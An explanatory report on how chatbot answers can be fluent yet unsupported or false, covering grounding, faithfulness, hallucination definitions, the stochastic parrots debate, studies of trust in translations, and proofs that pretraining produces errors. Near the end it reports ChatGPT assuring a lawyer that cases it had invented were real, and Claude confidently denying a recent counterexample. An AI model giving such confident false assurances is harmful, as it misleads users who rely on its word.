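# Fluency, faithfulness and trust in open-domain dialogue systems

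## What it means for a chatbot's answer to be grounded

An open-domain dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language on any subject they raise. The best-known examples now are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and earlier ones include research chatbots of about 2020, such as Google's Meena. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) contrasts Meena with closed-domain chatbots, which respond to keywords or recognised requests to complete a particular task. A program that sells train tickets is closed-domain. *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (2019) explains that designers typically build such a program from separate components around a schema, a list of what the task needs (origin, destination, date). An open-domain system has no such schema, so users can ask it anything, including things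 on which it has no good information.

"Any subject" is an imprecise description. In *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) point out that "domain" could mean the topic of a conversation or the kind of activity it is, such as gossiping, negotiating or asking for directions. When they sorted a sample of Meena's conversations by activity, almost all were small talk. They also doubted that ChatGPT was open-domain, since at the time it declined to chat or give opinions. The broader usage, which includes AI assistants, suits a discussion of grounding better because any program that accepts any question can give an unsupported answer.

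### How a reply comes out, one token at a time

Nearly all of these systems now run on a language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The model works in tokens, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe as whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply, with tokens x₁ to xₙ, is therefore a product:

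p(reply | conversation) = p(x₁ | conversation) × p(x₂ | conversation, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | conversation, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a user asks for the title of George Harrison's first solo album, and the reply so far is "His first solo album was". The model might give the token "Wonder" a probability of 0.6 and "All" a probability of 0.3 (these figures are invented), with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A program that always picks the most likely token will go on to write *Wonderwall Music*, which is correct. A program that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities will write "All" three times in ten. The model will then almost certainly continue with "Things Must Pass", giving the user a fluent but wrong answer.

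Real systems differ in how they pick tokens. LaMDA, Google's successor to Meena, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe in *LaMDA* how the basic version generated 16 candidate replies, choosing each token from the 40 most likely, and kept the candidate with the best score based on probability and length. Calculating that score did not involve checking a document. Developers have since added much more training, which changes the probabilities, but systems still generate replies by repeatedly picking the next token.

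### Three senses of "grounded"

Philosophers, psychologists and engineers mean different things by "grounding" language. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five notions in the literature. For chatbots, it is enough to distinguish three.

One sense of grounding concerns the connection between words and the world. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, so the learner never connects any of them to a real thing, such as a horse. Harnad proposed tying the elementary symbols to the senses, through internal copies of how things look and learned detectors for the features that distinguish a horse from a donkey. *A Primer on Computational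 Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) makes the same point: we find the meaning of many words in our experience of the world. Harnad had in mind programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, whereas language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think an analogous problem arises for vectors, but that some models can overcome it, even models trained only on text. The "stochastic parrots" argument is mainly about whether language models lack meaning.

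For psychologists of conversation, grounding is something two people do together. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use a recorded exchange in which a man they call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. "Have a car?" she asks. He says "Yeah," and then she answers no. Alan had uttered his question the first time, but he had not succeeded in asking it because Barbara had not understood. Speakers continue this process until both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. The result becomes part of their common ground, which is what each can take for granted with the other. A chatbot that asks which Harrison the user means is at least performing the outward steps of grounding in this sense.

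Engineers usually use "grounding" to mean a link between text and a body of data. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that researchers in natural language processing apply the word to any such link, including links to images and sound. Their example of the most common kind is a request for a weather report. The program looks up the answer in a database and puts it into words, and everyone assumes the database is accurate. Thoppilan and colleagues defined groundedness more narrowly for LaMDA. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, it is the percentage whose claims authoritative external sources can support. "That's a great idea" makes no such claim, so it is excluded. Skantze and Doğruöz warn that this measure has nothing to do with common ground.

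Source grounding, or support, means that a claim follows from an identified source, such as a document, a table or an earlier part of the conversation. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test for it by asking whether one could fairly put "according to" and the source's name in front of the claim. From here on, "grounded" has this sense unless the text names another. An answer can easily be grounded in one sense but not another. A program that copies sentences out of an encyclopedia gives supported answers even if none of its symbols connects to the world. Someone who has just seen a car crash can describe it in words that do connect to the world, even though no document supports the description.

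### One question, four replies

Rashkin and colleagues use Harrison's first album as their own example. Here is a source passage like theirs, with an error put in on purpose:

> George Harrison was an English musician. His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1967.

The passage gives the right title but the wrong year, since the album came out in November 1968. Suppose a user asks what Harrison's first solo album was, and the system is given this passage. It could give any of these replies.

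| Reply | Does it follow from the passage? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| A. "It was *Wonderwall Music*." | Yes | Yes |
| B. "It was *Wonderwall Music*, which came out in November 1967." | Yes | No, the year is wrong |
| C. "It was *Wonderwall Music*, the soundtrack to a film called *Wonderwall*." | The title does, the soundtrack does not | Yes |
| D. "It was *All Things Must Pass*, the triple album with 'My Sweet Lord' on it." | No | No, that album came out in 1970 |

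Fluency is how natural, grammatical and easy to read a text is, and the four replies are equally fluent. Plausibility is how likely a text seems to be true to a reader who has not checked it. *All Things Must Pass* isn't Harrison's first solo album, but Reply D may well be the most plausible of the four, because the album is far more famous than a 1968 film soundtrack and the other details about it are correct. Plausibility depends on the reader, and a Beatles collector would reject D at once.

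Faithfulness is the degree to which a response contains only what its given source and conversation support. A and B are entirely faithful, C is partly faithful, and D is not faithful at all. Factuality is whether a claim is true of the world, regardless of the source. A and C are factual, and B and D are not. An evaluator who checks replies against the passage will therefore prefer B to C, while one who checks them against the world will prefer the reverse, and neither is mistaken.

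Cases like Reply B occur in practice. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which puts a generated answer above the search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact and cited the joke as its source. The answer had a source, but it was still false. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that grounding in known sources does not guarantee accuracy. Grounding does let people judge how reliable the source is and how faithfully the reply reproduces it. Anyone who opened the article on bees could check its date, whereas Reply D gives readers no source to check.

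### Contradicting the source and adding to it

In most work on faithfulness, a hallucination is generated content that the relevant source does not support. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither confirms nor rules out. Reply D is intrinsic because the passage names a different album. The film soundtrack in reply C is extrinsic.

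*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from dialogue, where the source is the earlier conversation, any documents the system is given, or both. In these examples, the system has a passage that lists the four leading men in tennis as Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and Andy Murray. A reply that names "Roger Nadal" as a favourite is an intrinsic hallucination because it garbles the passage. A reply that picks Djokovic and mentions that he is in the world's top ten is an extrinsic hallucination because it goes beyond the passage. Ji and colleagues add that researchers tolerate more of this in open-domain dialogue than in summarisation, because a chatbot should also be engaging.

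Content can be true or false under either label. If the system had silently corrected the passage and given the year as 1968, its answer would have been true but still an intrinsic hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) construct a similar case, in which a document places the latest Summer Olympics in Cape Town and a user asks where, according to the document, the 2024 games took place. The answer "Paris" is factually correct, but it contradicts the document the user asked about.

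Extrinsic additions can also be true, and are sometimes welcome. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that summarised a news article about a London mayoral election and correctly put the election in 2016, though the article never mentions the year. The journalist's summary of the same article also added the year. Trained annotators examined one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the programs' summaries contained hallucinations, most of them extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Those programs were far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. But the models pretrained on large amounts of general text already had the highest share of true additions, and replies like C have probably become more common since.

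Studies define "hallucination" differently. Shao uses it for inaccurate output that looks plausible, which includes B and D but not C. Ji and colleagues measure output against the source, so C and D count as hallucinations and B does not. Bang and colleagues redefine extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the model's training data. By that definition, the soundtrack detail in C would not be an extrinsic hallucination, given how many web pages mention it. An out-of-date answer would not be one either. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games, its answer is wrong but consistent with its training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also distinguishes hallucination from factuality.

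That has some merit, because developers fix stale knowledge and invention in different ways. But outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by asking questions drawn from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and questions about things that do not exist. A user reading a single answer cannot run such tests and can only compare the answer with a source. From here on, this report therefore uses "hallucination" in its source-based sense, whether the content is true or false, except where a study counts only false content.

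### Retrieval

The source passage reaches the model through retrieval, in which a program searches the web or some other collection for documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the text that the model continues. The model still predicts tokens in the same way, but the probabilities now depend on the documents too. Adding the Harrison passage might raise the probability of "Wonder" from 0.6 to 0.98. This makes a faithful reply more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because the passage also makes "1967" more likely. Thoppilan and colleagues connected LaMDA to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and trained it to imitate crowdworkers who had used such tools to research factual claims.

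### Trust and reliance

A user's trust in a system is an attitude, the expectation that its answers will be good enough to act on. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer, repeating it or acting on it. The two often go together, but a pub quiz contestant who thinks chatbots are hopeless may still write down a chatbot's answer because time is running out, and a librarian who thinks highly of them may still look up every answer. Researchers can ask about trust in a questionnaire, but they have to watch what people do to measure reliance.

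Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Someone who accepts reply D overrelies, and so does someone who accepts reply B, even with the passage open. Rejecting reply A is the opposite error. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, for both people and systems. A user who feels 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time is badly calibrated, and so is a system that labels those answers "90% certain".

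## The "stochastic parrots" argument about fluent text

All four replies about George Harrison's first album read equally well, yet only one was both fully supported and true. The best-known account of why readers trust such prose anyway comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). Most of the paper covers other problems with building ever larger language models, such as the energy used in training, prejudices in web text, and datasets too big to document. In the one section on fluency, Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Such a model, they write, stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

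### The argument in steps

The authors make their case in continuous prose. As a list of steps, it runs roughly as follows.

1. People understand language by working out what the speaker believes and intends, with the help of common ground.
2. They do so automatically, even when the writer is absent and unknown to them. A reader forms a partial picture of the author and uses it to interpret the words.
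3. A language model's text does not come from an intention to communicate, from a model of the world, or from a model of the reader's state of mind.
4. The reader therefore supplies the meaning and coherence that seem to be in the text.
5. Readers also assume that some person or group answers for the truth of what they read, and behind a model's text there may be nobody who does.
6. Trust that rests on the text's apparent coherence is therefore misplaced.

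"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" illustrates coherence with an example from two other researchers, who had asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, who led the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. GPT-3 produced a long paragraph giving the leader's year of birth, a seat in parliament, and a series of military commands from Chechnya to Abkhazia. Someone who read that paragraph on a website would assume that a journalist had looked up these details, but no one had.

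Steps 1 and 2 draw on the psychology of conversation that Clark and others developed, and few critics dispute them. Step 3 is more contentious. The paper bases it on the claims that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine cannot do so. Most objections target this inference from what went into a model to what is inside it. Step 6 still leaves room for trusting a chatbot on other grounds, such as a good record on similar questions.

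### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Step 3 relies on an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), in which Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Form is anything observable, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. To understand e is to recover i from it. A learner that sees only the expressions never sees the intents paired with them, so more text doesn't help.

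In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands connected by a telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. O manages small talk, which has a mostly social purpose and only needs to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do with similar messages. A may well accept the reply, but all of its meaning comes from A's interpretation. Finally, A is chased by an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. O has nothing useful to send. GPT-2, a 2019 model, answered "You're not going to get away with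 this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

The catapult reply illustrates steps 2 and 4 well, while the bear example is meant to show that a lack of meaning will eventually show in behaviour. That prediction has not held up well. Current assistants give usable advice about bears and about countless other problems worded in new ways. Bender and Koller thought that doing this consistently from form alone would require memorising infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

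Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely on form. They argue, for example, that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, could not learn what running a program does. Colleagues objected that this code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a program should give. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner equipped to interpret those tests could perhaps learn what Java means, but said it would then have partial grounding as well as form. Developers now train assistants on images and on people's ratings of their replies, so by the same reasoning these assistants have also had more than form. The argument may still be sound in principle, but it no longer describes the chatbots that people use.

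### Trust in fluent mistranslations

An example from machine translation supports step 6. Bender and colleagues describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Translation differs from chat in that a human author did mean something. But a reader who doesn't know the original language, much like a chatbot's user, has a readable text and no easy way to check it.

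In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how such readers adjust their trust. They showed American adults five machine-translated news passages. Participants rated their trust in each translation and in the system as a whole, answered a question about what the passage meant, then saw a human translation and rated their trust again. Everyone saw the same good translations for the first, second, third and fifth passages, but the fourth translation differed by group. A control group of 29 people saw another good translation, 32 people saw a clumsy one that kept more of the meaning, and 28 saw a fluent one that got the meaning wrong.

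In Martindale and Carpuat's study, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation and recovered with the next good one. After the misleading translation it fell by 0.21, not significantly different from the control group. They had expected the misleading translation to do the most damage, since people would feel deceived. Trust in the misleading passage itself barely changed when people were shown the human translation that revealed the error (3.00 before, 3.11 after).

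This pilot study provides only weak evidence. It used a single example of each kind of error, and the clumsy passage was also fairly inaccurate. Nothing depended on participants getting the meaning right. The researchers also didn't check whether participants had understood the human translation, so some may never have realised that the fluent passage was wrong. That would still be worrying, but it would mean they had missed the errors rather than forgiven them.

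A larger study by an overlapping team helps to separate the two. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost there. Visitors read four of her messages, each with an English translation, and chose which of two photographs matched each message. Two of the translations contained errors. One message said she had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, and the right photograph showed a floor with characters on it. The translation, "Write letters and signs of many languages", wrongly suggested the other photograph, which showed a wall of sticky notes. After each choice, visitors learned whether they had been right.

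Misleading errors like this one made people with little or no Spanish choose the wrong photograph more often, but did not make them significantly less confident. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed errors of meaning. Those with none missed even the clumsy English, which other English speakers had spotted. When asked whether they would use the translator again, people who had met misleading errors were less willing than those who had met harmless errors of meaning, and about as unwilling as those who had met clumsy English. The differences were small, with the groups scoring between 2.81 and 3.00 on a five-point scale, but they suggest that errors of meaning lower trust once people find out that the errors misled them.

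Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who did not speak Spanish relied on bad translations because they could not assess them, not because they were confident the translations were right. This complicates the stochastic parrots argument, which attributes misplaced trust to readers imagining a speaker behind the words. Someone can rely on fluent text without imagining a speaker, simply because they have no alternative.

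### Fluency as evidence

The argument contains two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The strong claim is that language models work without meaning or a model of the world. The weaker claim is that fluency is a poor sign that a statement is supported. Most of the controversy has been about the strong claim, but a reader deciding whether to believe an answer needs only the weaker one, which can be established separately.

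An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds(supported, given fluent) = odds(supported) × P(fluent | supported) / P(fluent | unsupported)

In an example with invented figures, a student has read the set text for 80 out of 100 exam questions. The student writes fluently 90% of the time when answering from the text and 30% of the time when bluffing. This gives 72 fluent answers that are supported by the text and 6 that are not. A fluent answer therefore has a 92% chance of being supported, compared with 80% for all answers, so the examiner has some reason to consider style. A chatbot might also have support for 80 out of 100 answers but write fluently every time. The fraction in the formula is then 1, and a fluent answer still has an 80% chance of being supported.

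That calculation doesn't depend on whether the system understands meaning. It would hold for a chatbot that understood every word, just as it holds for a practised human bluffer. The weaker claim does need the empirical premise that a system writes about as fluently when its claims lack support as when they have it. Training tends to produce such systems, for reasons that the next section explains. Fluency may still help distinguish more accurate systems from less accurate ones, since the clumsiest chatbots have also tended to be the least accurate, but it is very little help in deciding which of one system's answers to believe.

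### Do the models lack meaning?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus story relies on the assumption that words get their meaning by referring to things. Many meaningful words, such as "justice", refer to nothing one could point at, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to particular objects. A country could issue stamps that were made of glass, too small to see, or tracked entirely online, and they would still be stamps because someone pays for them to have a letter delivered. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, like payment and letter. A model can learn many such relations from text, because people with those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi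 and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

One therefore has to look at how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell what it means by its words, because its training data and objective aren't enough. They cite research in which a model trained on text had recovered much of the structure of colour space, that is, which colours resemble which. They don't claim that models have all of human meaning. The octopus lacks some of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like, just as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked some of the meaning of "water".

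The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Bender and Koller allow that BERT, a 2018 Google language model, had "probably learned something about meaning", a useful but incomplete reflection of it. Piantadosi and Hill say that models have some aspects of meaning and lack others. They still disagree about whether relations between words count as meaning, or whether meaning must involve something outside language, as Bender and Koller define it.

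Other critics accept that meaning requires a connection to the world, but argue that models can have one. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state can be about something in the world if it has the right causal history, and they think training on human feedback can provide that history. For example, if raters who know when an album came out reward the correct year, a fact about the world has helped to shape the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, but they say explicitly that they are not claiming models understand language or have any conception of truth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related argument by Mandelkern and Linzen. We can refer to the Italian mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community that has passed his name down, and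 a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference in the same way. The survey also reports that about half of the natural language processing researchers who answered a 2022 questionnaire agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model only on written records of Othello games. It became good at suggesting legal moves, and they found strong evidence that it kept an internal representation of the board. The philosopher Magnus (2025) discusses this result in *On trusting chatbots* because it threatens his view that a chatbot has a model of discourse but not of the world. He replies that the Othello model was trained only on Othello, whereas a chatbot's training text also includes the history of the game and a good deal of Shakespeare, any of which can distort its answer. He describes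 any model of the board that a chatbot has as "merely a virtual model inside its model of all of discourse".

Magnus concedes more in that reply than he admits. If learning to predict move notation can produce a representation of the board, then learning to predict text can produce representations of what the text is about, a possibility that step 3 rules out. He is on firmer ground in doubting that a chatbot will use the right representation in a given answer, and this doubt matters more to the answer's reader than the metaphysics does.

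### Computer-checked proofs and one wrong answer

In 2021 Bender and colleagues wrote that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. Since then, models have started to do original mathematics. In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample, found by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three independent proof checkers, programs that test every logical step, and all three accepted it. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) had described how Claude worked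 largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way.

It is hard to describe this as haphazard stitching. Bender's side can reply that a formal proof is pure form, since a checker accepts or rejects it by rules that don't refer to meaning. The checker's verdict could also count as the kind of partial grounding that Bender and Koller found in unit tests. Both replies are consistent with what they wrote. They had already concluded that if models learned to translate accurately from form alone, accurate translation might not require understanding. But if every task that models succeed at is judged not to need meaning, no performance could count against the claim, and the remaining dispute is about how to define "meaning".

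Nobody has to trust Claude to accept the counterexample, because the checkers would have rejected a bad proof however well it read. But the checkers cover only the formal statement, so Go Check Yourself had to unpack the definitions separately to confirm that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces and not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. Someone reading an ordinary sentence about the theorem in a chat window has neither kind of check to rely on.

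The Jacobian conjecture shows how much the two can differ. The conjecture is that a polynomial function has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the function stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. A blog post, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), gives the function, which has three variables and a determinant of −2 everywhere. Anyone can check by hand that it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't have an inverse.

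The blogger had also asked Claude whether most mathematicians used to believe the conjecture. Claude replied fluently and confidently that the question rested on a mistake, because "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found". This was wrong, most likely because the model's training data ended before July. A Claude model had helped produce the counterexample only days earlier. Such mathematical ability is strong evidence against the view that models only parrot text, but it did not prevent this error.

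### Who answers for the text

Step 5, about accountability, doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. Bender and colleagues worry that generated text can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it". For them, accountability includes responsibility for telling the truth. It also helps to determine what words mean, since the same sentence can mean different things when different people say it. Developers can steer a model's output towards a topic or a style. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggest testing whether this amounts to communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

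An organisation could meet that test without changing the model, by answering for what it writes as a newspaper answers for its reporters. Often the responsibility falls on the user instead. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were.

Accountability also helps explain why fluent writing by people is better evidence than fluent writing by machines. A lawyer who invents a precedent risks a fine and a damaged reputation, so few well-written briefs contain invented precedents. In the formula above, this penalty lowers P(fluent | unsupported). A chatbot faces no such penalty during a conversation. Its developer may later lose customers or lawsuits, and can respond by training the next version differently, but that pressure affects the system's average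 performance and doesn't help the reader judge a particular answer.

### Judging a chatbot like a witness

Magnus asks what a user can do instead. He believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, and asks whether he could trust a chatbot even that far. He considers five methods people use to judge online claims and finds that each works badly.

Judging a text by its style is the method closest to the parrots argument. Among people, style and knowledge tend to go together, because someone who writes like a physicist has probably picked up some physics while learning to write that way. A chatbot produces the style whether or not the content is right. Magnus reaches the weaker claim about fluency by a different route, and he explains why trusting good prose was reasonable in the first place. He thinks relying on authority fails too, because a chatbot has no concern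 for the truth.

Implausible content is a good reason to reject a chatbot's answer, but plausible content is little reason to trust one, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish guesses from assertions as a careful person would. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and a reader can see that two of those names are wrong without knowing any philosophy. It is also unsafe to test a chatbot on familiar topics and then trust it on others. ChatGPT could give a good account of inductive risk, which is widely discussed in the philosophy of science, and then a terrible one of the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which is closely related but appears in only a handful of papers. When Magnus asked about the thesis first, ChatGPT replied that it had no information, so the good answer on inductive risk had made a bad answer on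 the thesis more likely.

The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once, and that anyone who is going to check a traditional source might as well start there. He is too pessimistic about repeated questions. In the earlier Harrison example, the program wrote "All" three times in ten, so asking it ten times would probably have shown that its answers varied, though repetition won't expose an error that the system makes every time. Magnus was also writing about chatbots without linked sources, mostly ChatGPT in 2023. A chatbot that links to documents can save the reader the trouble of finding them, and the reader can then check whether they support its claims.

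### The dispute over "bullshit"

Some philosophers prefer to call a chatbot's falsehoods "bullshit" rather than "hallucinations". They use the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a bullshitter doesn't care what is true, unlike a liar, who cares and tries to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024) that "hallucination" suggests the system is misperceiving something, when it was never perceiving anything. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, in which the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what he or she is up to. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and that whether it is hard depends on whether one can ascribe intentions to the program. Magnus likewise writes that a chatbot's sentences "could not be anything besides bullshit", since it has no notion of truth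 or falsity.

"Bullshit" avoids the everyday implication of "hallucination" that a false sentence is a malfunction, when a model produces its true and false sentences by the same process. But because the process is the same, "bullshit" applies to the correct reply about *Wonderwall Music* as much as to the wrong one about *All Things Must Pass*, so the word can't help a reader tell which reply is correct.

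Magnus's version also depends on the strong claim, since he infers indifference to the truth from the lack of a world model. Piantadosi and Hill would reject that premise, and they cite evidence that models carry some information about how likely they are to answer a question correctly. Even if a chatbot is indifferent to the truth, that doesn't settle whether to believe its output. The shop's website is indifferent too, and Magnus believes it because the shop has connected it to a record of what is in the warehouse. A chatbot's indifference would matter just as little if something tied its sentences as reliably to the facts.

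## Why training rewards plausible text over supported text

Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous collection of text, such as Wikipedia, news articles, books and forum posts. In post-training, developers turn this base model into an assistant, largely by rewarding some of its replies more than others. Text that scores well at either stage is often supported by a source, but unsupported text can score well too.

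### What pretraining scores

During pretraining, a program feeds the model a text and checks, at every position, how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty for a text is its loss, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. For a text x with tokens x₁ to xₙ, where p̂ is the model's probability,

loss(x) = −log p̂(x) = −[log p̂(x₁) + log p̂(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p̂(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

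Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the log-likelihood of the training text. Suppose one web page says that George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, and the model gives "Wonder" a probability of 0.6, as in the earlier example. The loss for that token is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Another page wrongly names *All Things Must Pass*, and the model gives "All" a probability of 0.3, so the loss for that token is about 1.20. Training on either page makes that page's token more likely, whether or not the page is correct. The loss depends only on the text and the model's probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether a document supports the sentence or whether the writer looked anything up.

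Training still rewards truth and support to some extent. If most pages name the right album, the model lowers its average loss by favouring that album. Where a page quotes a document and then summarises it, the model predicts the summary better by using the quotation, which is probably part of the reason retrieval works. But nearly every page in the collection, accurate or not, is written in grammatical English, while only a handful may mention a particular album. A model can therefore become fluent long before it is reliable on obscure facts.

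### From generating statements to classifying them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training data were true. They define "hallucination" as a plausible falsehood, so they would not count a true detail that the source lacks.

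Their proof rests on the idea that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Take a set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates something in E. Now give the model a test in which half the items come from the training text, and are therefore valid, and half are errors picked at random. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of items it misclassifies ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), then

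err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Every error that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of all errors that it accepts can't be larger than the probability that it generates one of those accepted errors. The valid statements it rejects make up some share of the training text, and a calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output among rejected statements. Little of that output can be valid, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all the valid ones together have at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two amounts of error gives the bound, which has a factor of 2 because each half of the test has a weight of one half in err_iiv.

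The remaining term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the training text contains an accepted statement and how often the model generates one. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss when one scales the probabilities of all accepted statements together. If δ were large, this rescaling would reduce the loss, so pretraining tends to keep δ small. The likelihood objective therefore pushes a model towards the conditions under which it must make errors.

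The bound is easy to check on a birthday that the model has no information about. A model that always answers will spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, 364 of them wrong. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the correct one, which makes err_iiv one half. With δ at zero, the minimum error rate under the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

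### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will meet such a question from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. Einstein's birthday appears on many pages, but other people's birthdays often appear only once, in an obituary. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

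The estimate comes from a method of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings in an unfamiliar wood are of species she has seen only once, about a fifth of her next sightings will probably be of species she hasn't seen at all. Similarly, facts that appear once in the training text indicate how many questions will be about facts that never appeared. The model may have memorised all the facts that appeared once. Its errors come from the unseen facts, because a calibrated model answers questions about them about as often as people in the training text answer such questions.

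The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% for N training examples:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The correction that depends on N is large for small collections. With a million examples it is about 0.12, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, this lower bound rises to 18%. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version that did not include user prompts or "I don't know" as a possible reply in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

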